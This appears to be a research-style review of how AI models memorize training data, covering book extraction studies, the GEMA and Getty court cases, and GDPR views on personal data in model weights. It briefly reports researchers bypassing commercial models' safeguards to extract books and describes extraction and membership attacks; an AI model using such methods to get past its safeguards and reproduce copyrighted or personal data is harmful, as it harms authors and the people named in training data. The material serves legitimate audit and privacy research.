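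The researchers also used Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, starting with only its first few words. The copy had a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step and gives the same result every time. They prompted the model for each new piece with its own previous output, and inserted the next chapter heading when it stopped at the end of a chapter. The copy is much stronger evidence of memorization than coverage is, because the model supplied all the text except those first words and the headings.

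### Books from commercial services

Models whose weights are secret can also recite books. *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the beginning of a book and, if the answer resembled the real text, repeatedly asked for more. The share of the book recovered almost word for word reached 95.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 4.0 percent with GPT-4.1. Both models produced text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced text without this step, and Lemley and Cooper describe the recovered portions as large.

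These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because the researchers chose settings for each model separately to recover as much text as possible, and a low figure can reflect either a refusal or a lack of stored text. Some attempts failed. All four models date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for their successors. The results do show that an audit of a closed model can produce strong evidence from output alone, at least when the model has memorized a book this thoroughly.

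### Why a long match is convincing

An auditor can't measure the false positive rate of either an extraction or a membership test on a commercial model. A long match is still convincing evidence of memorization, because the false positive rate would be tiny under any reasonable assumption.

As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran their procedure on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel that Llama 3.1 70B cannot have seen. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly $10^{-16}$, ten trillion times lower than the threshold. The passage averaged 0.48 per token, compared with the 0.87 needed to reach the threshold.

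A longer match is less likely to be accidental. If a model assigns each token a probability of 0.48, it would produce a given 500-token passage with a probability of about $10^{-159}$. An auditor could underestimate the chance of an accidental match by a factor of a billion and it would still be negligible, a margin for error that probes don't have. A long match therefore establishes that the model stores the passage, but not which copy it came from.

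### Where the inference weakens

The calculation requires a long passage. In their later paper on matched controls, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages with suffixes of different lengths. The model predicted the next token correctly for 65 percent of passages from its training data and 58 percent of newer ones, so a one-token match is almost no evidence of memorization. It completed 50 tokens for only one newer passage, which turned out to contain older text.

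*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned commercial models and then prompted them with detailed plot summaries of book excerpts. After fine-tuning, a GPT model's coverage of *Life of Pi*, which counts every run of five or more matching words, rose from about 5 to 52 percent. Cooper considers the procedure invalid because five words are too few, the summaries may supply some of the wording, and the study includes no test on books that the models cannot have seen. The study did remove five-word runs copied directly from the prompt, but a model can still assemble a matching phrase from words in different parts of a summary.

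The models may still have memorized the books, but without the missing control, nobody can tell how much of the 52 percent is memorization. Running the same procedure on a recent novel by the same author would give an estimate. Cooper wrote the critique after actual and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the study in court.

A prompt can also supply the content more directly. When Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat a text, it succeeded for 70.1 percent of passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of newer ones. This is clearly not extraction, but the same problem can affect more serious methods. One method searches for a string of tokens that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter. With a slightly modified success criterion, this worked on Llama 2 13B for Wayne Gretzky's famous line, but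 also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The string that produced Brunson's remark contained several words from it.

Formulaic text causes false positives even when the prompt doesn't give the text away. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that could complete sequences absent from their training data. After strict filtering of the training data, the sequences they could still complete included the alphabet, a series of weekdays with their dates, and a list of American presidents with their terms. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated part of the experiment on a smaller OLMo 2 model and found that many of the texts the model could complete were licenses and other boilerplate.

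A model can also assemble a text from near-duplicates. In one example, the model completed a dictionary page about the mushroom *Gyromitra infula* with "pronunciation", "translation" and "English dictionary definition of", each with the mushroom's name. The dictionary presumably uses the same wording for every entry, so the model only had to insert a new name. Cooper and colleagues object that such completions often do reflect memorization, because the filters can leave near-duplicates in the training data. Either way, the completion is not evidence that this particular page was in the data.

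Widely quoted passages cause the same problem. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues still extracted text from four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The extracted text included verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which Coates quotes. An auditor who wants to show that a model trained on a book should therefore exclude any passage that is easy to find elsewhere.

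### What extraction misses

Whether an extraction succeeds depends on how much of the book the auditor puts in the prompt. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. The standard 50-token test had therefore missed most of what the model stored.

Exact matching also rejects a passage if a single word differs. Chen and Shokri (2026) write in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that greedy extraction leaves around 90 percent of partially memorized training data unexplored. The model may have stored almost every token of such a passage but fail to rank the correct token first at a few positions.

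A passage has an enormous number of close variants, and estimating their combined probability by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that gives a lower bound on that probability with about as much computation as 20 attempts. When the matched-control study allowed differences of up to five tokens, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model would produce within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3 to 18.7 percent. The search also recovered exact passages, covering 1.8 percent of the book, that 100,000 random attempts would probably not have produced. A text can therefore be extractable even if random sampling is unlikely to produce it.

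Poor controls can also hide memorization. Cooper and colleagues found that twelve of their 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages contained text from before the training cutoff. Some of these scored so high that they raised the threshold for counting a passage as memorized. Removing the twelve increased the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest false positive rate.

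For these reasons, published extraction rates are usually lower bounds, and lawyers on both sides have misread them. Carlini, who led several of the early studies, warns that he wrote them to show that private data can leak. One defendant's filing said that a study of the image generator Stable Diffusion found only 109 near-copies among 175 million generated images. Those images came from running 350,000 selected captions 500 times each, so Carlini considers 350,000 the correct denominator. Even that rate would not be an estimate for copyrighted art, because the study did not look for it.

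Plaintiffs made the opposite mistake in a case over GitHub Copilot, which writes program code. They relied on a study by Carlini's group that mostly concerned other models and didn't test the plaintiffs' own code. The court found the study unpersuasive, and Carlini agrees. He advises lawyers to collect their own evidence about the model and the works in dispute.

### Extraction and probes on the same text

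A probe adds nothing to the token probabilities for determining whether a model can output a text. For a given prompt and sampling method, the probabilities determine exactly how often the text appears. Anyone who can record the activations can also compute the probabilities in the same pass with almost no extra computation, so a probe has to improve on them to be useful.

An internal signal might help determine what a model has stored. The probability of a passage after a short prompt didn't reveal most of what Llama 3.1 70B had stored of *Beloved*. A probe that could identify those passages without a longer prompt would be useful. It would also be useful if it could distinguish a stored paragraph from one that is merely easy to predict, which extraction can't do without a matched control.

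No published study seems to test directly how reliably internal signals show which books a model memorized. The book studies used token probabilities and output, not probes. Slonski mostly chose memorized texts by how well the model predicted them, as did Rupa and Andy, so their probes were bound to agree with extraction to some extent. Slonski's probe did recognize memorized text after added periods had ruined the model's predictions, which suggests that the activations contain information the predictions don't. But an auditor could remove the periods and compute the probabilities again.

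The study of LogitTrace, the detector for leaked mathematics problems, comes closer to a comparison. LogitTrace flagged far more of the rephrased problems than a test of exact completion did, but a test for exact wording would be expected to do badly on them. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* reports a general signature of memorization inside models and uses it to suppress recitation, not to find stored texts that extraction misses.

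A fair comparison would need texts that are known to be in or out of the training data without relying on either method. The Hubble models would be suitable because their training data includes randomly inserted passages. An auditor could compute the probability of each passage after short and long prompts, then fit one classifier to those probabilities alone and a second to the probabilities and the activations. If the second classifier found more of the inserted passages in held-out data at the same low false positive rate, the activations would have added information that the token probabilities lacked.

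## The evidence of memorization in GEMA v OpenAI, GEMA v Suno and Getty v Stability AI

Between November 2025 and July 2026, courts in Munich and London decided three cases about whether an AI model is itself a copy of works in its training data. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers and lyricists, won against OpenAI over song lyrics and against the music generator company Suno over melodies. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, lost its copyright claim against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Much of the difference in outcome comes from what the parties tried to prove. No party in the three cases is known to have offered activations, a probe or an inspection of the weights as evidence.

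### Song lyrics from ChatGPT

GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It claimed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two models behind ChatGPT, contained the lyrics and were therefore unlawful copies, and that ChatGPT's answers were further copies. According to Munich Regional Court I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, so GEMA only had to prove that the models had memorized them.

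GEMA's main evidence against OpenAI was a screenshot of one chat for each song. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of a named song, then for the chorus and the first two verses. In some chats they used a custom version of the chatbot that they had told to act as an expert who knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely. ChatGPT did not search the web in any of these chats, so the text had to come from the model.

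The answers differed from the originals in places, and the parties disagreed about why. GEMA said the models held the complete lyrics and the errors came from choosing tokens at random. OpenAI replied that the models held only statistical patterns and that the inconsistent answers showed nothing was fixed in them. It also accused the lawyers of provoking the output by trying prompts repeatedly and telling the chatbot to act as an expert.

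GEMA argued that because outsiders can't see what happens inside OpenAI's systems, the court should presume that a system has stored a text if someone puts the text in and the system later returns it. The court decided under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, which lets judges weigh all the evidence freely, and held that comparing the original lyrics with the output of a simple prompt can be enough to establish memorization. According to PwC's *LG München*, a summary of the ruling, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

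The court did not require an explanation of how the model memorised the lyrics, only that they could be reproduced from it. It said that "it can be left open how memorisation works in detail", as translated in the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025).

For long passages, this inference is sound, and researchers make the same one when a model recites a book. It is weaker for short passages. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court counted one output of 15 words as an infringement. Fifteen words may be enough to infringe a lyric, but researchers usually want at least 37 before they claim extraction. The lawyers' first prompt supports GEMA's case because it gave only the title, so the model had to supply the words.

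Token probabilities, which measure a model's confidence in each token, were available and would have been better evidence. According to the judgment, researchers can use them to recognize memorized content, and OpenAI's programming interface can return them. GEMA alleged that they are often close to 100 percent for memorized text. (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer presents this as a finding of the court, but the judgment's summary of the dispute attributes it to GEMA.) Random sampling can introduce errors into a stored lyric, so comparing each lyric's exact probability with that of lyrics written after the models' training would have answered OpenAI's point about inconsistency.

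### Melodies from Suno

In the second case, GEMA claimed that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained the music of five songs and the chorus of a sixth. Munich Regional Court I (2026) again had no dispute about membership to resolve, because Suno had downloaded the songs from YouTube and trained on them. But the comparison was harder than with lyrics, because the outputs were new recordings that resembled the originals. The court had to decide whether they were similar enough and whether memorization explained the similarity.

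GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno's generator the original lyrics, the title and a broad style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt repeatedly, and Suno made two recordings each time. For each song, they filed the recording that documented the infringement most clearly.

| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings to choose from |
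|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 8 |

Suno mainly objected that the prompts had produced the similarity. In its view, the lyrics' syllable count and stress pattern dictated the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The court disagreed, reasoning that lyrics influence which notes a singer stresses, but that composers can set the same words to entirely different tunes, such as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", the output had the same tempo, key and four-part structure as the original, and nearly the same melody in the chorus. The judges listened to the recordings in court, compared the scores and ruled out coincidence.

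They also cited *Bob's Confetti* (2025), by Roh, Novack and colleagues, as evidence that Suno's model is particularly prone to memorization. In that study, nonsense lyrics that sounded like the real ones could elicit music close to the original song.

Suno also argued that its weights were mathematically too small to hold even 1 percent of the training data, and asked why the model should have stored these six songs in particular. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything. The experiments with books support the court, since the same model memorized a few books almost whole and most hardly at all. Suno itself had suggested to the court that some songs might be stored because training data can contain several versions of a work, which leads the model to learn a stronger link between the title or lyrics and the music.

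Suno asked for a court-appointed expert to examine whether the model stored the songs, but the court refused. It treated whether weights amount to a copy as a question of law, and said it was not assuming that the model worked like a database or produced exact copies. It also criticized Suno for not offering another plausible explanation of the outputs. GEMA formally had the burden of proof, but once it had shown that the outputs were strikingly similar to songs in the training data, Suno in effect had to explain the similarity some other way.

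### Choosing the best of 352 recordings

The court saw no problem in the repeated prompts, because entering the same prompt again does not steer the model toward a particular song. The court is right about steering, but repetition also lets the plaintiff choose the closest match. Suppose a model never trained on a song would produce an equally close match with probability $q$ per recording. With 352 recordings, the chance of at least one such match is about 30 percent if $q$ is one in a thousand, but only 0.035 percent if $q$ is one in a million. Nobody measured $q$, but for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" it is probably tiny, because the likeness extends over so much of the song. The chorus of "Mambo No. 5" is less certain, since the court itself describes it as essentially one two-bar motif with two variations, although GEMA needed only four prompts. GEMA could easily have run a control by entering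 the lyrics of songs released after the model's training, equally often, and checking how closely the best recordings matched the real melodies.

The court also reasoned that one output per song was enough because the core of the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same probabilities. Determinism doesn't distinguish a stored song from any other, because a deterministic model gives every possible melody some fixed probability, including melodies it has never processed. The evidence of storage is that a song's probability is far higher than it would be if the model hadn't been trained on it.

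GEMA lost one part of its case against Suno because it filed only selected outputs. It had asked the court to find that Suno made the songs available to the public on demand. The 176 attempts were enough to prove memorization, but the court rejected the on-demand claim because a user who may need up to that many attempts cannot get the song at a time of their choosing. GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing recordings, but it did not file them after Suno disputed this. The court did find that Suno had infringed a broader right to communicate the songs to the public.

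### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

Getty had dropped most of its copyright case against Stability AI by the time the High Court in London ruled on November 4, 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claim about training. Getty also dropped its claim about specific outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty had to prove that Stable Diffusion was such an article.

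Getty argued that the finished model was an infringing copy simply because creating its weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It did not try to prove that the model stored its photographs. The judge accepted that an intangible thing can be an article, but not that a model can be an infringing copy of a work it has never contained. She found that the trained model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", in a passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), and that its weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that there was evidence that Stability AI had used Getty's photographs for training, so the claim did not fail on membership.

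The finding is therefore weak evidence about what Stable Diffusion memorized. Getty had not argued that the model stored any of its photographs, so the judge did not have to weigh competing evidence. Carlini's group had extracted near-copies of some training images from Stable Diffusion.

Getty also had a trademark claim, because Stable Diffusion sometimes generated images bearing Getty's marks. Such a mark is good evidence that the model learned from many Getty photographs, but not that it stored any particular one.

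### Whether weights can be a copy

The Munich court's legal argument, which it set out at length in the Suno judgment, has three steps:

1. A copy is any physical fixation of a work from which people can perceive it, directly or with technical aids. The weights are on a server, so a work memorized in them is physically fixed.
2. The form of storage doesn't matter. An MP3 file is a copy of a song although it leaves out detail, and some image files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file.
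3. The music generator and a simple prompt are technical aids that make the song audible.

Suno replied that a copy has to be a precise, separately identifiable object, and that no device can play a model's parameters. It relied on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the taste of a cheese spread is too subjective for copyright. The Munich court answered that only the protected work has to be this precise, and that a song clearly is.

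The English ruling conflicts with the German judgments less than it seems to. The Munich court inferred from outputs that the works were in the model, while Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy even if the works were not in it. Neither German judgment depends on Getty's argument. An English court would face a harder case if Stable Diffusion could recognizably reproduce a particular photograph. The English judge described weights as learned patterns, which is close to what OpenAI argued in Munich. The Munich court held that the difference between stored data and patterns did not matter as long as the lyrics could be reproduced. An English court might agree, or it might hold that patterns capable of producing a photograph still don't store it. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a commentary on the first Munich ruling, expresses unease about the word "storage"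 and argues that the capacity to reproduce a work is what matters, because the law gives authors control over reproduction, not memorization.

In Germany, a finding of memorization can decide a case even where the training might have been lawful. An exception in EU and German law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns and other information. The Munich court accepted that this exception covers copies made to prepare training data, but held that it does not cover works that remain in the weights, because keeping them there serves no further analysis. In the Suno judgment, the court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all.

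None of the three rulings is final. In September 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed OpenAI's case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the firm listed an appeal in the Getty case as pending in May. The Suno judgment is not final either, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The first Munich judgment mentions *Like Company*, a Hungarian case that raises related questions before the EU's Court of Justice. Reed Smith expected that ruling in September 2026. The court's interpretation of EU law binds German courts but not English ones.

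### Memorized copies in the United States

American copyright law also defines a copy broadly, as an object in which a work is fixed by any method and from which people can perceive it, if necessary with a machine. The Munich court quotes the U.S. Copyright Office as reasoning that weights containing a memorized work meet this definition, because they don't change after training and software can display the work. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the Office concluded that whether weights are a copy of a work depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from it.

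Two US federal rulings in June 2025 dealt with memorization without deciding whether weights are copies. In the case against Anthropic, the judge assumed that the models retained compressed copies of the authors' books and still held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the evidence was that nobody could get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book. This fits the very low coverage of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B.

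The Munich court also applied American law in the Suno case, because Suno had trained its model in the United States. It left open whether the weights were copies under that law. But it rejected Suno's fair use defense for the copies made during training, relying partly on the same recognizable outputs that were evidence of memorization.

### What a probe could have added

A probe would have added very little in GEMA v OpenAI. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, and the screenshots already showed them. The main factual dispute was whether the models held the lyrics themselves or only statistical patterns, and token probabilities would have been more direct evidence on that question than a probe. GEMA also had no access to the activations that a probe requires.

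The question in Suno's case was better suited to a probe, because it was whether the melody came from the model's memory or from constraints in the prompt. But the prompt contained the original lyrics, which the model had probably processed many times. A probe that detects familiar material might respond to those lyrics even if the model had not stored the tune. To rule this out, an expert would need comparison songs whose lyrics the model had often processed but whose melodies it had never processed. With such songs, however, the expert could compare the recordings the model generates without using a probe, and judges could listen to them. Suno had the weights and could have offered a low probe score in its defense, but the probes tested so far can miss stored text, so a low score would have been weak evidence when the melody was recognizable.

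An internal signal would have been most useful to Getty, if it had chosen to argue that the model stored its photographs. Stability AI had made the weights available for download, so Getty could have examined them without the company's help. Even if Stability AI blocked prompts on its own service, Getty could still have tested a downloaded copy. Getty had a large archive to check, and a probe might have helped it choose which photographs to try to extract, even if the probe was often wrong. The extracted images would then have been the evidence for the court.

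The Suno judgment leaves some room for evidence from inside a model. The court said that a copy can exist even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge and full access to the weights. A decoder that turned activations back into a readable lyric might show that the model holds such a copy, provided the lyric came from the model and not from the decoder's own training. A probe's score could only support an inference that the model contains the work.

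## Personal data in model weights under European data protection law

GEMA and Getty had to prove their cases, but European data protection law can put the burden on the developer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information that relates to them, including in some cases the right to have it erased, but it doesn't apply to anonymous information. A developer who claims that a model trained on personal data is anonymous has to show that nobody can realistically get the data out. The share of cases a test misses therefore matters more here than its false positive rate. A false alarm creates some unnecessary work for the developer, while a missed case leaves someone's address or diagnosis in a model that is treated as outside the GDPR.

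### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. In September 2024, the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights in a form that looks nothing like the original, and someone may still be able to extract it. Authorities therefore have to judge each model separately, except that a model built to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

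For any other model, two things must be very unlikely:

1. Someone extracts training data about a person directly from the model, including by methods that only sometimes succeed.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, but gives no numerical threshold. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The first condition concerns people with direct access to the model, so a filter on a chatbot's output helps only with the second. White-box methods are therefore relevant even if the developer never publishes the weights, although the EDPB accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one.

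The EDPB expects authorities to look at how the developer tested the model. Its examples are tests for membership inference, attribute inference (working out an unknown fact about a person), recitation of training data, and exfiltration, model inversion and reconstruction attacks, which try to recover the data itself. It doesn't mention probes, but the list is open-ended. Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried. If the documentation doesn't convince an authority that the developer's measures worked, the authority can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even if it hasn't extracted any data itself.

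How much a passed test is worth depends on how many cases it misses. Suppose the chance that a model stores a given person's address is $\pi$ before the test, and the test finds a share $s$ of stored addresses and raises no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}.$$

If $\pi$ is 10 percent and a test that finds 95 percent of stored addresses doesn't find a given address, the chance that the model stored it falls to about 0.6 percent. If the test finds only 4 percent of stored addresses, the chance falls only to 9.6 percent. A comparison with the twin of OLMo 2 achieved roughly that 4 percent rate for membership at a low false positive rate. The developer can measure $s$ by adding invented people to the training data, some once and some many times, and counting how many the test recovers.

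The requirement to protect every person is harder to meet. If a developer tries to extract data about 3,000 randomly chosen people and gets nothing, it can be 95 percent confident that the test would succeed for less than about 0.1 percent of people. In training data that mentions 10 million people, that could still be about 10,000 people.

### The Hamburg view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) took the position that no language model stores personal data. On this view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model. A company can also keep a model on its servers without data protection law applying to the storage, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. The argument has four steps:

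1. A model splits "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights hold only how such fragments relate to each other.
2. The EU's Court of Justice has treated items such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. A fragment such as "ller" does not.
3. The weights therefore contain nothing that relates to a person, whatever means someone has to analyze them.
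4. Extraction doesn't change this. A match with the training data can be a coincidence, and an attack may take disproportionate effort or be illegal.

The third step is the weakest. The individual letters in a printed directory don't identify anyone either, but the directory still contains addresses. The Commissioner replies that a model produces every text anew and has no key that restores its training data. That is true of most training text, but Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book from its first few words, so a model can retain some long sequences in order. The EDPB also considers that encoded information can relate to a person even if the connection isn't apparent.

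The fourth step raises a more serious question, because the law disregards means that take disproportionate effort. Researchers had reported an extraction attack that cost about $200. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection objects that this paid only for the 25 million queries, not for the expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text to see which were real. But someone who asks about her own address can recognize it without the training data, and a stranger can check a phone number by calling it.

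The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft from July 2026, makes the effort argument harder to sustain. A company that can't identify people itself still counts as having the means if it could easily hire someone who can. A legal ban counts as a barrier only if it actually restrains the people concerned, and it may not restrain cybercriminals. The draft also supports a position between those of the two authorities, because it accepts that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a law firm's analysis, treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts are likely in each application. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices might then hold anonymous data, unless it is likely to pass the model on to someone who could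 extract more.

Denmark's authority has taken a view similar to Hamburg's. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues the opposite, that a model which has memorized personal data could itself be personal data.

### What authorities have asked for since

The EDPB's draft on anonymization has three criteria: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer facts about the person. Under the draft, authorities should judge an identification technique by whether its answers are precise and reliable enough to single someone out and treat that person differently. An extracted phone number easily meets that standard, but a probe score for a web page is very unlikely to, since it doesn't reveal what the page says about anyone. The consultation on the draft ran until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's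 *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). A companion draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), recommends removing personal data before training, for example with filters that recognize its format.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has gone furthest in demanding technical proof. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) advises developers that in most cases they will have to attack their own model. Getting the model to recite training data with a few quick prompts establishes memorization, but failing to do so doesn't rule it out. Rare records, duplicates and precise details such as addresses in the training data are warning signs of memorization. Developers should start with easy attacks, and once one succeeds, they may stop and assume that all kinds of training data are equally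 exposed. In the CNIL's example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then on patient reports, and simple queries extract some of the public text. The hospital can treat the patient data as extractable too, or test further to show that it is less exposed.

If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours, and the CNIL can require retraining or withdrawal. A developer whose analysis was sound and well documented is not necessarily at fault. There is no standard set of tests yet. The CNIL's *PANAME* describes a project in which the authority and three partners planned to spend 18 months on a shared software library for testing model privacy.

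No European authority appears to have published a decision that depended on a technical test of a model's weights. Enforcement has concentrated on other questions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many global technology companies, reviews its work on AI from 2021 to 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The report's observations on the technology come under headings such as transparency, legal basis and children, but no heading concerns tests for memorized data. In December 2026, the authority announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it was in talks with several of these companies about AI agents and model training.

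### Why a phone number is harder to test than a book

A 50-token match with a book is convincing evidence of memorization because chance can't plausibly produce it, but personal details are much shorter. If a model produces the last seven digits of someone's phone number on the first attempt, that is still good evidence, because a random guess would be right once in ten million times. But an auditor who samples 100,000 different numbers has a 1 percent chance of hitting the right one by luck. Other details are easier to guess. If a news story in the training data names someone's street and the street has eighty houses, a model has a one in eighty chance of naming the right house by luck. Many work email addresses can be guessed from a name and an employer.

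A private person's details may also appear only once in the training data, and a single copy usually leaves a faint trace, as it did with Wei and colleagues' biographies. Such details are short, so the text before them can distort a probe's score, as it did with Slonski's probe.

Facts about one person may be scattered over many pages, so the auditor has no single document to test. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, instead test whether the training data contained any information about the person. They give the model a name and a few clues, ask questions modeled on investigative interviews, and train a classifier on how similar the answers are to each other. The classifier uses only generated text and reached an AUC of 0.97. Their theoretical argument assumes that a model never states a true fact about someone absent from its training data, which isn't realistic for facts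 it can guess. A positive result also doesn't show whether the model learned the person's address or only their profession.

### Measured leaks of names, numbers and diagnoses

The best way to allow for guessing is to compare the model with a similar one that never saw the detail. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for fine-tuned models with 70 million to 8 billion weights. It used student essays with names, phone numbers and addresses marked; invented files on job applicants; and real medical cases with invented patient identifiers added. In the medical test, the researchers trained the model to diagnose each case from its description. They then removed the description and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone, so a correct answer had to come from memorization or a guess.

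They split each dataset at random and trained one model on each half. For a given detail, the target model is the one trained on the half that contains it, and the other is the reference. The target reference advantage (TRA) is the log ratio of the target's probability to the reference's, averaged over the detail's tokens. Zhang, Shang and Li used the same log ratio on Pythia. Suppose a phone number has seven tokens, and the target gives each a probability of 0.5 while the reference gives each 0.1. The TRA is then $\log 5$, or 1.61, and the target is $5^7$, about 78,000, times as likely to produce the number. Both models give an easily guessed email address a similar probability, so its TRA is near zero.

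Developers usually stop fine-tuning when the loss on unseen text is lowest. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorization kept growing until training had run about ten times as long. Stopping early prevented much of it, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details, which personal data often consists of. In an extreme test, 1 to 10 percent of 2,000 training examples included a question about an applicant's "favorite number", a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. Even with early stopping, the scores separated these numbers from unseen ones almost perfectly in every run.

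As a remedy, they penalized the target model during training for every token whose TRA exceeded a threshold $\epsilon$. If every token of a detail stays below the threshold, the target model is at most $e^{L\epsilon}$ times as likely as the reference model to produce that detail, where $L$ is the number of tokens. For seven tokens and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, this limit is about two. The penalty brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

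A developer could give an authority such measurements as evidence, but an average can hide the people at greatest risk. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack barely beat chance overall but was almost perfectly accurate at detecting whether some patients' records were in the training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' own scores use token probabilities, so their study doesn't show whether activations would reveal more.

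### Whether membership inference is a real threat

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, argue that regulators and researchers overestimate the danger from membership inference. In their view, an attack is a real threat only if it could reveal something sensitive, works on a competitive model that isn't overfitted (much better on its training data than on new data), is reliable, and costs a reasonable amount. For reliability, they require that at least 95 percent of flags are correct when a share $p$ of 10 percent of the candidates are members:

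$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

An attack that finds half the members would need a false positive rate below 0.3 percent. By this measure, the comparison of OLMo 2 with its twin has a precision of 30 percent. Jebreel and colleagues, who reviewed attacks on classifiers rather than language models, conclude that membership attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions and that defending against them can make models needlessly worse.

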